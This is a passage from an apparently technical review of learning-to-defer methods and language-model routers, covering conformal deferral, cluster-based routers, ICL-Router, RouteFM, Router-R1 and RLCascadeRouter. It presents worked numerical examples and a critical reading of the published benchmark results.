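Developers could avoid the rounding by using the predicted probability directly. They would replace the indicator $\mathbb{I}[m_e=y]$ in the loss with 0.70, and the deferral score would then converge to the value for an accuracy of 70%. FixMatch would still contribute little for such a radiologist, because an accurate estimate of 0.70 is below the 95% threshold.

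Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. Their method needs a clean set of initial answers, in which an expert is consistently right or consistently wrong on each type of image. They say it gives up robustness to noise in return for needing fewer answers. That may be a poor trade for a hospital, because experts are normally inconsistent on hard cases.

The predictor also had an advantage in the experiments that it would lack in practice. Its image network was large, while the classifier was a small network that misclassified almost a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images. The predictor could therefore often identify the class of an image when the classifier could not, and use that class to predict whether the expert would be right. A hospital would use its best network as the classifier, and a predictor with the same network would be no better at identifying the class of doubtful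 scans. Giving the predictor the true label as an extra input would help, since every training case has one.

It is also unclear how much the second round of training contributes. The trained predictor already estimates a new expert's chance of being right on a new case. A system could defer whenever that estimate is at least as high as the classifier's confidence, without generating any synthetic answers. Joint training might still improve the classifier, but the published comparisons do not include this simpler system.

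### Prediction sets instead of a trained rejector

In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit train no deferral rule. They decide which cases to defer with conformal prediction, a method that turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of plausible labels. Verma and colleagues had already used conformal methods in learning to defer, but to select a group of experts to consult on a case.

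To build the sets, a developer needs some calibration cases with true labels that the classifier hasn't trained on. In the simplest version, the score of a case is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, so a high score means that the classifier was badly wrong. The developer then chooses a miscoverage rate $\alpha$, the share of cases in which the set may miss the true label. With $n$ calibration cases, the threshold $\tau$ is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, when the scores are in ascending order. The prediction set for a new case is

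$$C(x)=\{k:\ 1-p_k(x)\leq\tau\}.$$

With 99 calibration scans and $\alpha=0.10$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.25. A scan with probabilities of 0.6 for pneumonia, 0.3 for heart failure and 0.1 for no disease gets a set containing pneumonia and heart failure. A scan with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 for the same labels gets a set containing only pneumonia.

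If the new scan comes from the same source as the calibration scans, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, even if the classifier's probabilities are unreliable. This is because the new scan's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, and it is at or below the threshold in 90 of them. An overconfident classifier gets higher scores on its mistakes, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets.

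The guarantee is an average over all cases, so the sets could miss a rare condition much more often than 10% of the time. It also doesn't determine how accurate the whole system will be, but it does limit the errors on cases where the set has a single label, which the classifier answers itself. Each such error means the set missed the true label, so these errors can make up at most a share $\alpha$ of all cases.

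### Choosing who separates the remaining labels

When several labels remain, the system sends the case to the expert who is best at telling those labels apart. Bary and colleagues call this criterion "segregativity" and compute it from each expert's past performance on each class. As a simplified version, one can average an expert's accuracy over the labels in the set. Suppose two radiologists, V and W, are available for the scan that may show pneumonia or heart failure:

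| | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises pneumonia | 75% | 90% |
| Recognises heart failure | 70% | 85% |
| Recognises no disease | 98% | 60% |
| Average over all three | 81% | 78% |
| Average over the two labels in the set | 72.5% | 87.5% |

The system sends the scan to W, even though V is slightly better overall. V's advantage comes mainly from rarely misjudging healthy chests, and "no disease" is no longer a plausible label. If the plausible labels were heart failure and no disease instead, V would average 84% and W 72.5%, and the system would send the scan to V.

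This choice uses the same kind of information as a competence profile. But unlike the reference rule, the conformal method decides whether to defer based only on the number of labels in the set, before considering which experts are available.

### Accuracy with real and constructed experts

An earlier version of Bary and colleagues' paper tests the method on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H, which both contain answers from real people. They used three classifier architectures (ResNet-18, VGG-11 and DenseNet-161) and three ways of scoring labels. With the best scoring for each classifier, the results were:

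| Dataset | Classifier | Classifier alone | Conformal method | Share of images deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-18 | 93.1% | 99.4% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10H | VGG-11 | 92.4% | 99.6% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10H | DenseNet-161 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 96% |
| ImageNet-16H | ResNet-18 | 97.6% | 98.1% | 4% |
| ImageNet-16H | VGG-11 | 97.5% | 98.6% | 6% |
| ImageNet-16H | DenseNet-161 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 2% |

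Sending every image to the most accurate available person gave 98.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10H and 96.2% on ImageNet-16H, so the method beat both the classifier and this person in every row. The ImageNet-16H test sets had only 200 images each, and the gains over the classifier were half an image to two images per set.

The system reached its CIFAR-10H accuracies by deferring most of the images. A hospital that could defer only 20% of its cases could not run it this way. But the system spread the work widely. With VGG-11, it sent each person it consulted about 4 images on average, compared with 49 when the most accurate person answered everything.

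Choosing people by the labels in the prediction set had a smaller effect than deferring to accurate people. When Bary and colleagues kept the prediction sets but always asked the most accurate person available, CIFAR-10H accuracy was still about 99.0%. Choosing by the labels instead removed roughly 40% to 55% of the remaining errors. This helped more when the people were less accurate. When only the least accurate quarter of the annotators remained, the method's lead over the best available person grew from 0.39 to 3.03 points.

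These figures are probably optimistic. They are for the miscoverage rate that gave the highest accuracy, and they assume perfect knowledge of each person's accuracy on each class. The pool was also large, with about 2,500 annotators, judging by how often a random choice picked the same person again. If a person's record included their answer to the test image, it would also have leaked information, because someone with no errors on any label in the set must have been right on this image, as long as the true label is in the set.

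Bary and colleagues tested the assumption of perfect knowledge by sampling 5 to 20 answers per class from each annotator's record. Accuracy fell with smaller samples, and with VGG-11 it dropped below the most accurate annotator's at around 15 answers per class. This comparison puts the method at a disadvantage, because identifying the most accurate annotator also takes knowledge that a hospital wouldn't have.

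The revised version replaces ImageNet-16H with the HAM10000 skin lesion dataset and compares the method with trained deferral systems. Bary and colleagues claim that the method needs up to 91.3% fewer labels per expert while maintaining accuracy when data are scarce, and that it cuts training time by two orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-10H, accuracy stopped improving at about 80 answers per class, or 800 per expert. On HAM10000, it stopped improving at about 10 per class, but they used 20 to be safe, which makes 140 per expert. No single CIFAR-10H annotator gave 800 answers, so the experts in this version must be simulated or combined from several people.

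They also used 700 cases with expert answers to choose the miscoverage rate and the scoring method. If every expert had to answer these too, the totals would rise to 1,500 and 840, which are 85% and 92% below the 10,000 answers per expert used for full population training. The claimed reduction of 91.3% therefore depends on which answers are counted and on how many labels the competing system uses. Training on synthetic answers required only 100 real answers per expert on CIFAR-10, although the experts were much simpler.

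### Adding an expert without retraining

To add a radiologist to the conformal system, a hospital has them read a set of old scans, counts their correct answers in each class and adds the results to the table of experts. No weights change, and the hospital can remove a radiologist by deleting their row. At half a minute per case, 140 cases take 70 minutes and 800 take almost seven hours. The hospital can also replace the classifier without having the experts reread any scans, provided it recalculates the threshold on calibration cases and keeps the old miscoverage rate.

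The system treats an out-of-population expert like any other newcomer. It has no prior information from a training population about what experts are usually like, so unusual strengths enter the table directly. The same lack of information is a disadvantage when a newcomer's record is short, because a few unlucky answers count in full, whereas a rule trained on many radiologists could discount them as implausible.

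A new expert may also make the old miscoverage rate unsuitable. In the tests on CIFAR-10H, the best rate rose as the experts got weaker, which made the sets smaller and left more cases to the classifier. The system accounts for the experts' general skill through this one rate, and finding it requires cases that the experts have answered.

Using one number for all cases is a crude substitute for comparing the expert with the classifier on each case. Under the earlier threshold, which admits labels with a probability of at least 0.25, the scan with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has two labels in its set, so the system defers it. This loses 20 points of expected accuracy if the only radiologist on duty is right on 40% of such scans. On a scan with probabilities of 0.76, 0.20 and 0.04, the system answers "pneumonia" itself, which loses 19 points if a radiologist who recognises 95% of every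 condition is free. The reference rule would get both decisions right using the same table of experts, if the classifier's probabilities are reliable.

Like a competence profile, the table assumes that an expert is equally good at every case within a class. Bary and colleagues concede that some trained systems can do better here. In hate speech detection, for example, a moderator may understand one dialect better than another, and a rejector that reads the post can learn this difference.

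Without joint training, a small classifier also can't specialise in the cases its expert gets wrong. This wastes some of the classifier's capacity when the team is stable, but when staff change every few months, it prevents any class of scans from depending on a radiologist who has left.

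## Adding a language model from its scores on sample prompts

A router sends each query to one of several language models, and its list of experts changes much faster than a hospital's. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in a data insight on GPT-4's lead that its Capabilities Index changed leader 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Askin, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Federate the Router* that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, grew from about one million models at the end of 2024 to over two million a year later. If a developer had to retrain the router for every useful new model, the router would rarely be up to date.

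Language models are easier to assess than radiologists because they can answer any prompt on demand. A developer can run every model once on the same set of prompts and represent each model by its scores. This way, no model can look better just because its prompts were easier. Radiologists' context sets often contain different cases, so one radiologist may look better than another because the scans were easier.

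### What a router compares

A router usually has no classifier of its own, so every query goes to some model. Let $a(x,m)$ be the chance that model $m$ answers query $x$ correctly and $c(x,m)$ the cost of the answer. The best choice is

$$m^*(x)=\arg\max_m\big[a(x,m)-\lambda\,c(x,m)\big].$$

The number $\lambda$ is the accuracy a developer would give up to save one unit of money. With two models, one of them free, the rule is the same as Mozannar and Sontag's rule with a deferral cost. The free model serves as the classifier, and the router uses the other model only if the gain in accuracy is at least $\lambda$ times that model's cost.

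### Error rates by cluster

Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, describe a method called UniRoute. Its simpler version works as follows:

1. A text encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then divides the prompts into $K$ groups, each with a centre.
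2. The developer runs every model on sample prompts with known answers and records its share of wrong answers in each cluster.
3. For a new query, the router finds the nearest centre and compares the models' records in that cluster.

Askin and colleagues use a similar router that also records each model's average cost per cluster. With $\eta_{k,m}$ for the error rate of model $m$ in cluster $k$ and $c_{k,m}$ for its average cost there, the router picks the model with the smallest total

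$$\eta_{k,m}+\lambda\,c_{k,m}.$$

To add a model, the developer fills in one new row of error rates and costs. The clusters and the other models' rows stay the same.

The table of error rates is like a competence profile, but with clusters instead of classes. Unlike the reference rule, the router doesn't need class probabilities, because it can compute a prompt's cluster from the prompt itself.

In their second version, Jitkrittum and colleagues replace the fixed clusters with a learned map that can assign a query partly to several clusters. The router then averages a model's error rates over the clusters, weighted by the query's membership in each. The developer fits the map to the training models' answers, but a new model's error rates still come only from its own answers.

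### Two models, three clusters and a price

Suppose a developer has a model called Small, which costs 0.1 cents per prompt, and wants to add a model called Large. The price on cost is 10 points of error per cent, so the developer would accept ten more errors in a hundred prompts to save one cent on each. If the true error rates and costs were known, the router would choose as follows:

| Cluster | Small's error | Large's error | Large's cost | Small's total | Large's total | Choice |
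|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% | 15% | 1.5 cents | 0.51 | 0.30 | Large |
| Code | 25% | 15% | 0.8 cents | 0.26 | 0.23 | Large |
| General knowledge | 10% | 8% | 0.6 cents | 0.11 | 0.14 | Small |

If the clusters are equally common, the router has an error rate of 13.3% at an average cost of 0.80 cents. Always using Large gives an error rate of 12.7% at 0.97 cents. The router costs 17% less but loses 0.7 points of accuracy, so at this price it improves the combined total by only one point. Always using the best single model is therefore a hard baseline to beat, and a router with poor estimates of the models' error rates can easily do worse.

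Suppose the developer estimates the error rates from 20 prompts per cluster. In the code cluster, Small should miss about five and Large about three. If Large happens to miss four instead of three, its estimated error rate is 20% and its total is 0.28, so the router switches to sending all code queries to Small.

The router picks Large only if Small misses at least two more prompts than Large does. If the models' mistakes are independent, the router has a 42% chance of wrongly picking Small. Both models tend to miss hard prompts, which makes the comparison less noisy, but the chance would still be 39% if Small missed every prompt that Large missed. With independent mistakes, the chance of a wrong choice falls to about a quarter with 200 prompts per cluster and about 5% with 1,000. In mathematics, where the totals differ by 21 points, the router chooses correctly about 95% of the time with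 only 20 prompts.

More candidates make the problem worse. If 30 models are each wrong on 20% of a cluster and each is scored on 20 prompts, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets at most one prompt wrong, again assuming independent mistakes. That model would appear to have an error rate of 5% or less, and the router would send it the whole cluster even though it is no better than the others.

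Running Large on 1,000 prompts in each of the three clusters would reduce sampling error and cost only about 29 dollars. Finding 3,000 prompts with reliable reference answers is harder, but a developer can reuse them for every new model.

### What the guarantee covers

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that both versions of UniRoute estimate the best possible routing rule, and they bound the excess risk, which is how much worse the estimated rule is than the best one. To see why such a bound exists, suppose the router's estimate of every model's total is within $\epsilon$ of the truth. The chosen model may then look up to $\epsilon$ better than it is, and the best model up to $\epsilon$ worse, so the chosen model is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best one.

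Askin and colleagues separate the possible errors for a cluster router. In an informal version of their theorem, the average loss compared with the best router is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$2\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big\|x-\mu(x)\big\|+2\kappa\,\Delta+2(1+\lambda c_{\max})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2KM/\delta)}{2\,n_{\min}}}.$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the centre nearest to the query and $\kappa$ limits how quickly a model's performance can change between neighbouring prompts. The first term is therefore the error from treating all prompts in a cluster alike. The second grows with $\Delta$, the largest mismatch within any cluster between the sample prompts and the queries the router will receive. The third is sampling error, where $M$ is the number of models, $c_{\max}$ the highest cost and $n_{\min}$ the smallest number of scored prompts that any model has in any cluster.

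Using more clusters shrinks the first term, because queries lie closer to their centres, but leaves fewer prompts in each cluster, which increases the third. In the example, with 20 prompts per cluster and 95% confidence, the third term is 0.85, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.03 would take about 16,000 prompts per cluster. Like the bound on demonstrations for a competence profile, this bound covers the worst case and greatly overstates how much data a typical router needs.

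The third term applies equally to new and old models because each model's error rate is computed only from its own answers. This bound therefore doesn't require new models to resemble old ones, unlike the guarantee for a population of experts. The drawback is that the cluster router learns nothing from earlier models that would help it interpret a new model's short record.

Jitkrittum and colleagues report that UniRoute routed effectively among more than 30 unseen models on public benchmarks.

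### Adding three models from scattered records

An organisation's most realistic prompts are often private, and each organisation may have tried only a few models. Askin and colleagues let several organisations build one router without sharing their prompts. Each organisation, or client, clusters its own prompts and sends only the cluster centres and sizes to a server. The server merges these into common clusters and returns them. The clients then compute each model's average accuracy and cost per cluster, and the server combines the averages, giving more weight to clients with more prompts.

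The experiment simulated ten clients with RouterBench, a dataset of 11 models' answers to prompts from eight sources. Only one model answered each training prompt. Each router's score was the normalised area under the curve of its accuracy over a range of weights on cost. The shared cluster router scored 0.747, and routers that each used a single client's data scored 0.655. Much of the difference probably comes from sampling error, because dividing one client's prompts among 11 models and many clusters leaves very few answers to average for each model in each cluster.

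Askin and colleagues withheld three models while building the router, then had each client run them on 10% of its prompts. To add them, the cluster router needed only their averages, and its trade-off between accuracy and cost improved once the three models were available. This improvement shows that the new models' records were good enough to be useful, which is a lower standard than matching a router built with full records of all 11 models.

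### A new output for each new model

Askin and colleagues also tested a neural router that scored about the same as the cluster router, 0.750. A shared network turns the prompt's embedding into features, and each model has its own small output layer, or head, that predicts the model's accuracy and cost from those features. To add a model, the clients train a new head on its answers and freeze everything else. Adding the three withheld models improved this router too.

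The new head is like the extra output that Verma and colleagues' multi-expert system would need for an eleventh radiologist. Freezing the shared network means that training takes little compute and the predictions for the old models don't change. But that network learned only from the old models which differences between prompts matter. If all of them handled French and English equally well, its features may not distinguish the two languages, in which case the new head could not represent a model that is weak in French.

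A head does have one advantage over a table of averages. It fits all the new model's answers together, so answers to code prompts can inform its predictions for mathematics if the two share features. But this flexibility also lets it fit noise when there are few answers. Developers also have to choose training settings for the head that work for each new model, whereas a table of averages needs no tuning once the clusters are set.

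### A record that a language model reads

*ICL-Router* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model with seven billion weights as the router. The router learns how to interpret a model's record, so it doesn't need a new head for each new model. "ICL" stands for in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input.

Hundreds of full prompts would make the input very long, so an encoder and a small projection network compress each one into a single vector. Training has two stages. In the first, the router learns to reconstruct the original prompts from their vectors. In the second, it receives a model's record,

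$$P_m=\big((v_1,c_1),\dots,(v_{500},c_{500})\big),$$

where $v_i$ is the vector for prompt $i$ and $c_i$ states whether model $m$ answered it correctly. The router also receives a new query and learns to predict whether the model will get it right. In use, it makes this prediction for every candidate and picks the one with the highest chance of success. It does not consider cost.

Wang and colleagues chose the 500 prompts to distinguish the models, since a prompt that every model gets right does not help tell them apart. They started with eight models and took 125 prompts that exactly one model had answered correctly, and 125 each for exactly two, three and four models. Leaving out the first training stage lowered accuracy by more than two points.

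The models were all small, with between seven and nine billion weights. On test questions from five benchmarks used in training, and on five others, the average accuracies were:

| | Benchmarks used in training | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 69.1% | 59.8% |
| Best model for each benchmark | 73.2% | 65.7% |
| EmbedLLM (fixed list of models) | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| RouterDC (fixed list of models) | 72.3% | 63.1% |
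| ICL-Router | 76.3% | 66.5% |

ICL-Router beat the best single model by about seven points, both on the benchmarks it had trained on and on the others. Simply using the best model for each benchmark would achieve most of this gain. ICL-Router beat that stronger baseline by 3.1 points on the benchmarks it had trained on, and by only 0.8 on the others. In these tests, it was also at least as accurate as EmbedLLM and RouterDC, which, unlike ICL-Router, need retraining for every new model.

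A record of 100 prompts was enough to reach 74.9% accuracy on the first group and 65.4% on the second. Accuracy was slightly lower with 1,000 prompts than with 500, so a longer record doesn't always help a learned router, even though it makes a cluster average more precise.

Wang and colleagues then added five newer models without retraining the router. Accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.9% on the first group and from 66.4% to 69.9% on the second. When they added the same models to MODEL-SAT, a router that works from text descriptions of models, its gains were less steady. They did not compare ICL-Router with a router retrained on all 13 models. Some of the improvement may have come from having better models to choose from. To measure how well the router used them, one would need the accuracy of the best single model in the enlarged pool.

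### A router trained on many routing problems

ICL-Router learned to read records from eight models. *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (Lai and Ye, September 2026) introduced RouteFM, which learns from a much larger variety of models and tasks. RouteFM applies the idea behind meta-learning for human experts, but each of its training tasks is a whole routing problem.

Lai and Ye combined four public collections totaling about 1.7 million records of how a model did on a query. Each training episode uses one task from one collection and includes 6 to 24 unnamed models, a record of 8 to 1,024 scored queries for each model, and 16 to 32 new queries to route. Across 160,000 episodes, the network learns to predict each model's quality and relative cost on the new queries. Developers then freeze the network and supply only the records of the models they have.

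RouteFM has about 13 million weights and processes a record in three steps. Attention layers first condense it into 24 vectors that summarise the model. For a new query, the network then retrieves relevant information from both this summary and the individual records, much as cross-attention does with a radiologist's demonstrations. A final set of layers compares all the candidates with each other. The order of the candidates doesn't affect the result, so a model isn't disadvantaged by being added last.

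Part of the training loss measures the quality of the routing decision itself. If $y_m$ is the true quality of model $m$'s answer and $\pi_m$ the share of the choice that the router's predictions give to it, the loss is

$$\max_m y_m-\sum_m \pi_m y_m.$$

Suppose the router gives a share of 0.73 to a model that answers correctly and 0.27 to one that doesn't. The loss is then 0.27, the share given to the incorrect model. If both models answer correctly, the loss is zero whatever the shares are.

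For the main test, Lai and Ye used MMR-Bench, a collection of 10,370 questions about images with the answers of nine models. They had kept it out of training. Each router received the same number of scored queries per model from the dataset in question. "Best average" means always using the model with the highest average score in those records:

| Scored queries per model | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 40% of the dataset |
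|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | 70.7 | 73.1 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 75.8 |
| UniRoute | 69.9 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 74.3 | 76.1 |
| ICL-Router | 70.5 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 73.3 | 74.5 |
| RouteFM | 73.2 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 76.1 |

UniRoute did worse than the best average until it had 40% of each dataset. This would be expected from sampling error, because dividing 8 or 64 answers among clusters leaves very few in each. A separate regression for each model, another design that fits a small component per newcomer, scored below the best average in every column. RouteFM's lead over the best average was 2.6 points with eight queries but only 0.4 with 40% of the dataset. Training on other routing problems therefore helps mainly when records are short.

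Lai and Ye reran the competing methods themselves, and some were probably at a disadvantage. ICL-Router was given at most 64 queries per model in the first four columns, although it was trained with 500, and it was given only the text of questions about images. On RouterEval, a text benchmark, it scored about 15 points below the best average. That is hard to reconcile with its original test results, so the records or questions may have differed too much from those it was trained on. TRouter and InferenceDynamics have the same scores as the best average in every column, which suggests that their reimplementations always picked the same models as that simple rule.

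Other evidence supports simple methods. *Generalising LLM Routing using Past Performance Retrieval* (2026) found that averaging a model's scores over the most similar past queries matched or beat a more complex router on five benchmarks. This averaging worked for unseen models with as little as 1% of the historical data. In Lai and Ye's tests, however, a similar method scored below the best average in all the MMR-Bench columns. It used the ten nearest queries, so with a record of only eight it used them all, however irrelevant. The success of a simple method may therefore depend on its settings and on how much data that 1% is.

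### RouteFM against retraining

Lai and Ye also treated each of the nine MMR-Bench models in turn as a newcomer. The other eight had records of 64 queries, while the newcomer's record grew from zero to 64. They refitted the competing routers each time the record changed and kept RouteFM frozen. With eight answers from the newcomer, RouteFM already did better than all the refitted routers. With 16, routing among nine models also did better than routing among the original eight. A developer with fewer than 16 answers might therefore want to collect more before adding the model. The results are averages over the nine newcomers, so they don't show how the router handled the strongest one.

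Lai and Ye also tested whether training on the new benchmark would help. They trained the same network from scratch on 20% of MMR-Bench and fine-tuned the finished RouteFM on the same data. Without fine-tuning, RouteFM beat the network trained from scratch by 1.1 points with records of eight queries, and by 0.2 to 0.6 points with longer records. Fine-tuning changed RouteFM's accuracy by at most 0.13 points in either direction.

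However, the frozen router depends heavily on the routing problems it was trained on. When Lai and Ye left out LLMRouterBench, the collection that supplied 45% of the episodes, accuracy with eight queries fell by 4.1 points, to 69.1%. Always using the model with the best average would then have been better. RouteFM thus still relies on a version of the population assumption, which now applies to the whole routing problem as well as the individual models.

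### When the sample prompts mislead

All these routers rely on a model's scores on the sample prompts to predict how it will do on live traffic. A cluster router chooses a model separately for each cluster, so it doesn't matter if some clusters are more common in live traffic than in the sample. But within each cluster, the sample prompts have to resemble the live ones. Suppose the code samples are short exercises, but users need help with large old programs on which Small and Large both fail 30% of the time. The router still picks Large, whose true total is now 0.38, over Small, whose total is 0.31.

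Askin and colleagues give the example of a client whose prompts are mostly about biology, in a group where hardly any other client has such prompts. In simulations with clients that differed greatly from one another, the shared neural router did worse for some clients than a local router trained on the client's own data. So they average the two routers' predictions, giving more weight to the router with smaller errors on the client's prompts. If the shared router's average error is 0.30 and the local router's is 0.10, the local prediction gets a weight of 0.75. For the clients they show, the mixture generally did at least as well as the better of the two routers. A client could use the mixture for a new model only after running that model on some of its own prompts.

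ICL-Router deliberately chooses prompts that separate the models, which makes its sample differ from live queries. Suppose half of the live queries are so easy that every model gets them right, and the developer leaves them out of the sample. A 20-point difference between two models on the sample is then only a 10-point difference on live queries, which may not justify the more expensive model. ICL-Router avoids some of this problem because it also trains on ordinary queries and ignores cost. A table of error rates built from the same 500 prompts would exaggerate the value of strong models.

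A new model's training data may also have included the sample prompts. Suppose a third model costs as little as Small and is wrong on 30% of code queries, but has memorised the answers to 30% of the code samples. Its measured error rate is 21% and its total is 0.22, just below Large's 0.23, so the router sends it all the code queries even though its true total is 0.31. Adding more prompts from the same source would make the 21% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 30%.

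This bias particularly favours newcomers, because only models released after the prompts became public can have trained on them. Wang and colleagues took their 500 prompts from public benchmarks and added five recent models, so memorised answers could have affected the records. The makers of MMLU-CF, one of their test benchmarks, filtered its questions to avoid this problem. Before the new models were added, ICL-Router scored 64.99% on MMLU-CF and the best single model scored 64.98%. This near-tie is weak evidence of contamination, because ICL-Router failed to beat the best single model on two of the other four unfamiliar benchmarks. Private prompts are safer, provided the companies that run the models don't train on the queries they receive.

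A newcomer much stronger than every earlier model would force the router to extrapolate. On ICL-Router's 500 prompts, the original eight models were right 31% of the time on average, by construction, so a model that got 90% right would have a record unlike any in training. The set also excludes every prompt that none of the eight could answer, so the newcomer's record wouldn't cover the kind of query where it would help most. The five models that Wang and colleagues added did raise accuracy, but they had at most 12 billion weights, so this tested moderately stronger newcomers at best.

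A cluster router doesn't have to extrapolate, since it can use error rates as low as zero without retraining. But its sample prompts can be too easy to distinguish strong models. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of answering all 20 prompts in a cluster correctly, and would then look the same as a perfect one. Developers can add harder prompts, but they would have to run the older models on them too. This costs little, unless a provider has already withdrawn one of those models and it can no longer be run.

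## Adding a model or clinician from a written description

A stand-in radiologist may start a shift before reading any warm-up scans, and a company may want to use a new language model on the day of its release. In both cases, the system has no demonstrations or scores, only a written description. For clinicians, Tailor and colleagues suggest listing years in practice, certificates and training, and the quality of past diagnoses. This list would replace the encoded context set as the expert representation $\psi_e$, and the rest of the method would stay the same.

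They did not test this version, and nobody appears to have published a test of it for learning to defer since. A rough calculation shows what such facts could be worth. Suppose radiologists' accuracies on a condition average 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a score built from the metadata has a correlation of $r$ with accuracy. The score then explains a share $r^2$ of the variance in accuracy. A record of $n$ demonstrations explains a share $n/(n+15)$, so the two are equally informative when

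$$n=\frac{15\,r^2}{1-r^2}.$$

| Correlation of metadata with accuracy | Equivalent number of demonstrations |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 14 |

The hospital would first have to estimate the correlation from its training experts, and ten are too few. If it measured a correlation of 0.5 among ten radiologists, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.19 to 0.86, so it couldn't even be sure that experience helps.

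Past diagnostic quality is a special case because it already summarises the clinician's answers. A breakdown by condition would amount to a competence profile based on another hospital's cases, and it would overstate the newcomer's skill if those cases were easier.

### How Router-R1 uses descriptions

For a language model, the description can be a paragraph of text that the router reads. Zhang, Feng and You (2025), in *Router-R1*, use a language model with three billion weights as the router. It handles a question as follows:

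1. The router receives the question and a short description of each candidate model.
2. It writes out its reasoning, then either answers or names a candidate and writes a question for it.
3. The system runs that candidate and adds the reply to the router's input.
4. The router repeats steps 2 and 3 as needed, with at most four calls, and gives a final answer.

Zhang, Feng and You trained the router by reinforcement learning on 14,000 questions with a pool of six models. A badly formatted response earns −1. Otherwise the reward is

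$$(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,R_{\text{cost}},$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 if not, and $R_{\text{cost}}$ is higher for cheaper calls. The main experiments set $\alpha=0$, which ignores cost. To add a model, a developer appends its description to the prompt and changes no weights.

The abstract mentions descriptors such as pricing, latency and example performance, but the descriptions printed in the appendix contain none of these. GPT-4o wrote those descriptions by summarizing public model cards, the pages where developers describe their models.

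### Two unseen models

Zhang, Feng and You added two models that the router had not seen in training. The description of LLaMA3-ChatQA-1.5-8B presents it as a specialist in conversational question answering, and that of Palmyra-Creative-122B recommends it for stories, poetry and marketing copy. The results on four sets of factual questions were:

| Benchmark | Exact match before | Exact match after | F1 before | F1 after |
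|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.8% | 38.2% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| TriviaQA | 70.6% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 77.8% |
| PopQA | 38.4% | 40.2% | 44.7% | 46.4% |
| HotpotQA | 35.2% | 34.6% | 44.9% | 45.9% |
| Average | 45.8% | 46.3% | 53.8% | 54.9% |

F1 gives partial credit for answers that share words with the reference answer. Each benchmark had 500 questions, so exact match changed by −3, +8, +9 and −3 questions, a net gain of 11 out of 2,000. If the larger pool switched a tenth of the answers between right and wrong, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.7 points, which is larger than the 0.55-point gain.

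Zhang, Feng and You conclude that the router inferred the new models' strengths from their descriptions and assigned queries accordingly, but they don't report how often it called either one. A router that ignored both would also have kept its score, and ignoring a creative-writing model would be sensible on factual questions. The test therefore shows only that adding two descriptions did not hurt the trained router's performance. That was not guaranteed, because the score of an untrained model prompted to split each question and assign the parts fell from 30.5% to 25.4% when the pool grew.

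The router also had better information about the original six models. According to Zhang, Feng and You, the descriptions only guide its early decisions, and it then learns each model's strengths from the rewards. Without a cost term, it came to rely on the most capable model, LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct. For the router to choose a new model, that model's description has to outweigh a preference learned from thousands of rewarded answers.

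### How RLCascadeRouter scores a newcomer

*RLCascadeRouter* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a router that can call up to three models in turn. After each answer, it either returns that answer or picks another model. A text encoder turns each model's description into a list of numbers. A shared network then scores each remaining model using its list, the query, the latest answer, the models already called and the cost so far. Because none of the network's outputs is tied to a particular model, it can score a new model as soon as it has a description.

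The router receives each model's past performance and cost on similar types of query, calculated from the training data, as well as its description. These values are a score-based representation, like a cluster router's table. Huang and colleagues don't say what values they entered for the unseen models. If they entered real scores, the experiment tested more than descriptions. If they left the values blank, the network received an input that may never have appeared in training.

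### Replacing the three most-used models

In the replacement test, Huang and colleagues removed GPT-5, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the three models the router had used most. They put in Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Qwen3-235B, and kept the old weights. They then trained another router on the new pool for comparison:

| | Original pool | New pool, no retraining | New pool, after training |
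|---|---|---|---|
| Reported average | 59.32% | 53.97% | 60.61% |
| Plain mean of the nine benchmarks | 68.1% | 58.9% | 68.5% |
| Queries sent to the replacements | 0% | 98.18% | 97.59% |
| Total cost | 82.74 | 72.76 | 174.76 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that the old router kept 91% of its original average and reached 89% of the average of a router retrained on the new pool. The reported averages don't match the unweighted means, perhaps because they give larger benchmarks more weight. Using unweighted means, both figures fall to 86%. The old router trailed the retrained one most on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, scoring 66.0% against 86.8%.

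Huang and colleagues read the 98.18% as evidence that the router can actively use new models. But both routers sent almost all queries to the replacements, and their scores differed by 6.6 points on the reported average. Most of that loss must therefore come from which replacement the old router chose for each query, or from when it stopped. The share of queries sent to the replacements doesn't measure either.

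Huang and colleagues do not compare the router with always using the best newcomer. Their main results include each model's score on its own, which allows a rough comparison over the same nine benchmarks:

| Rule | Mean score |
|---|---|
| A random replacement for each query | 54.6% |
| RLCascadeRouter, no retraining | 58.9% |
| Always Gemini-2.5-Pro | 61.8% |
| The best replacement for each benchmark | 65.4% |
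| RLCascadeRouter, after training on the new pool | 68.5% |

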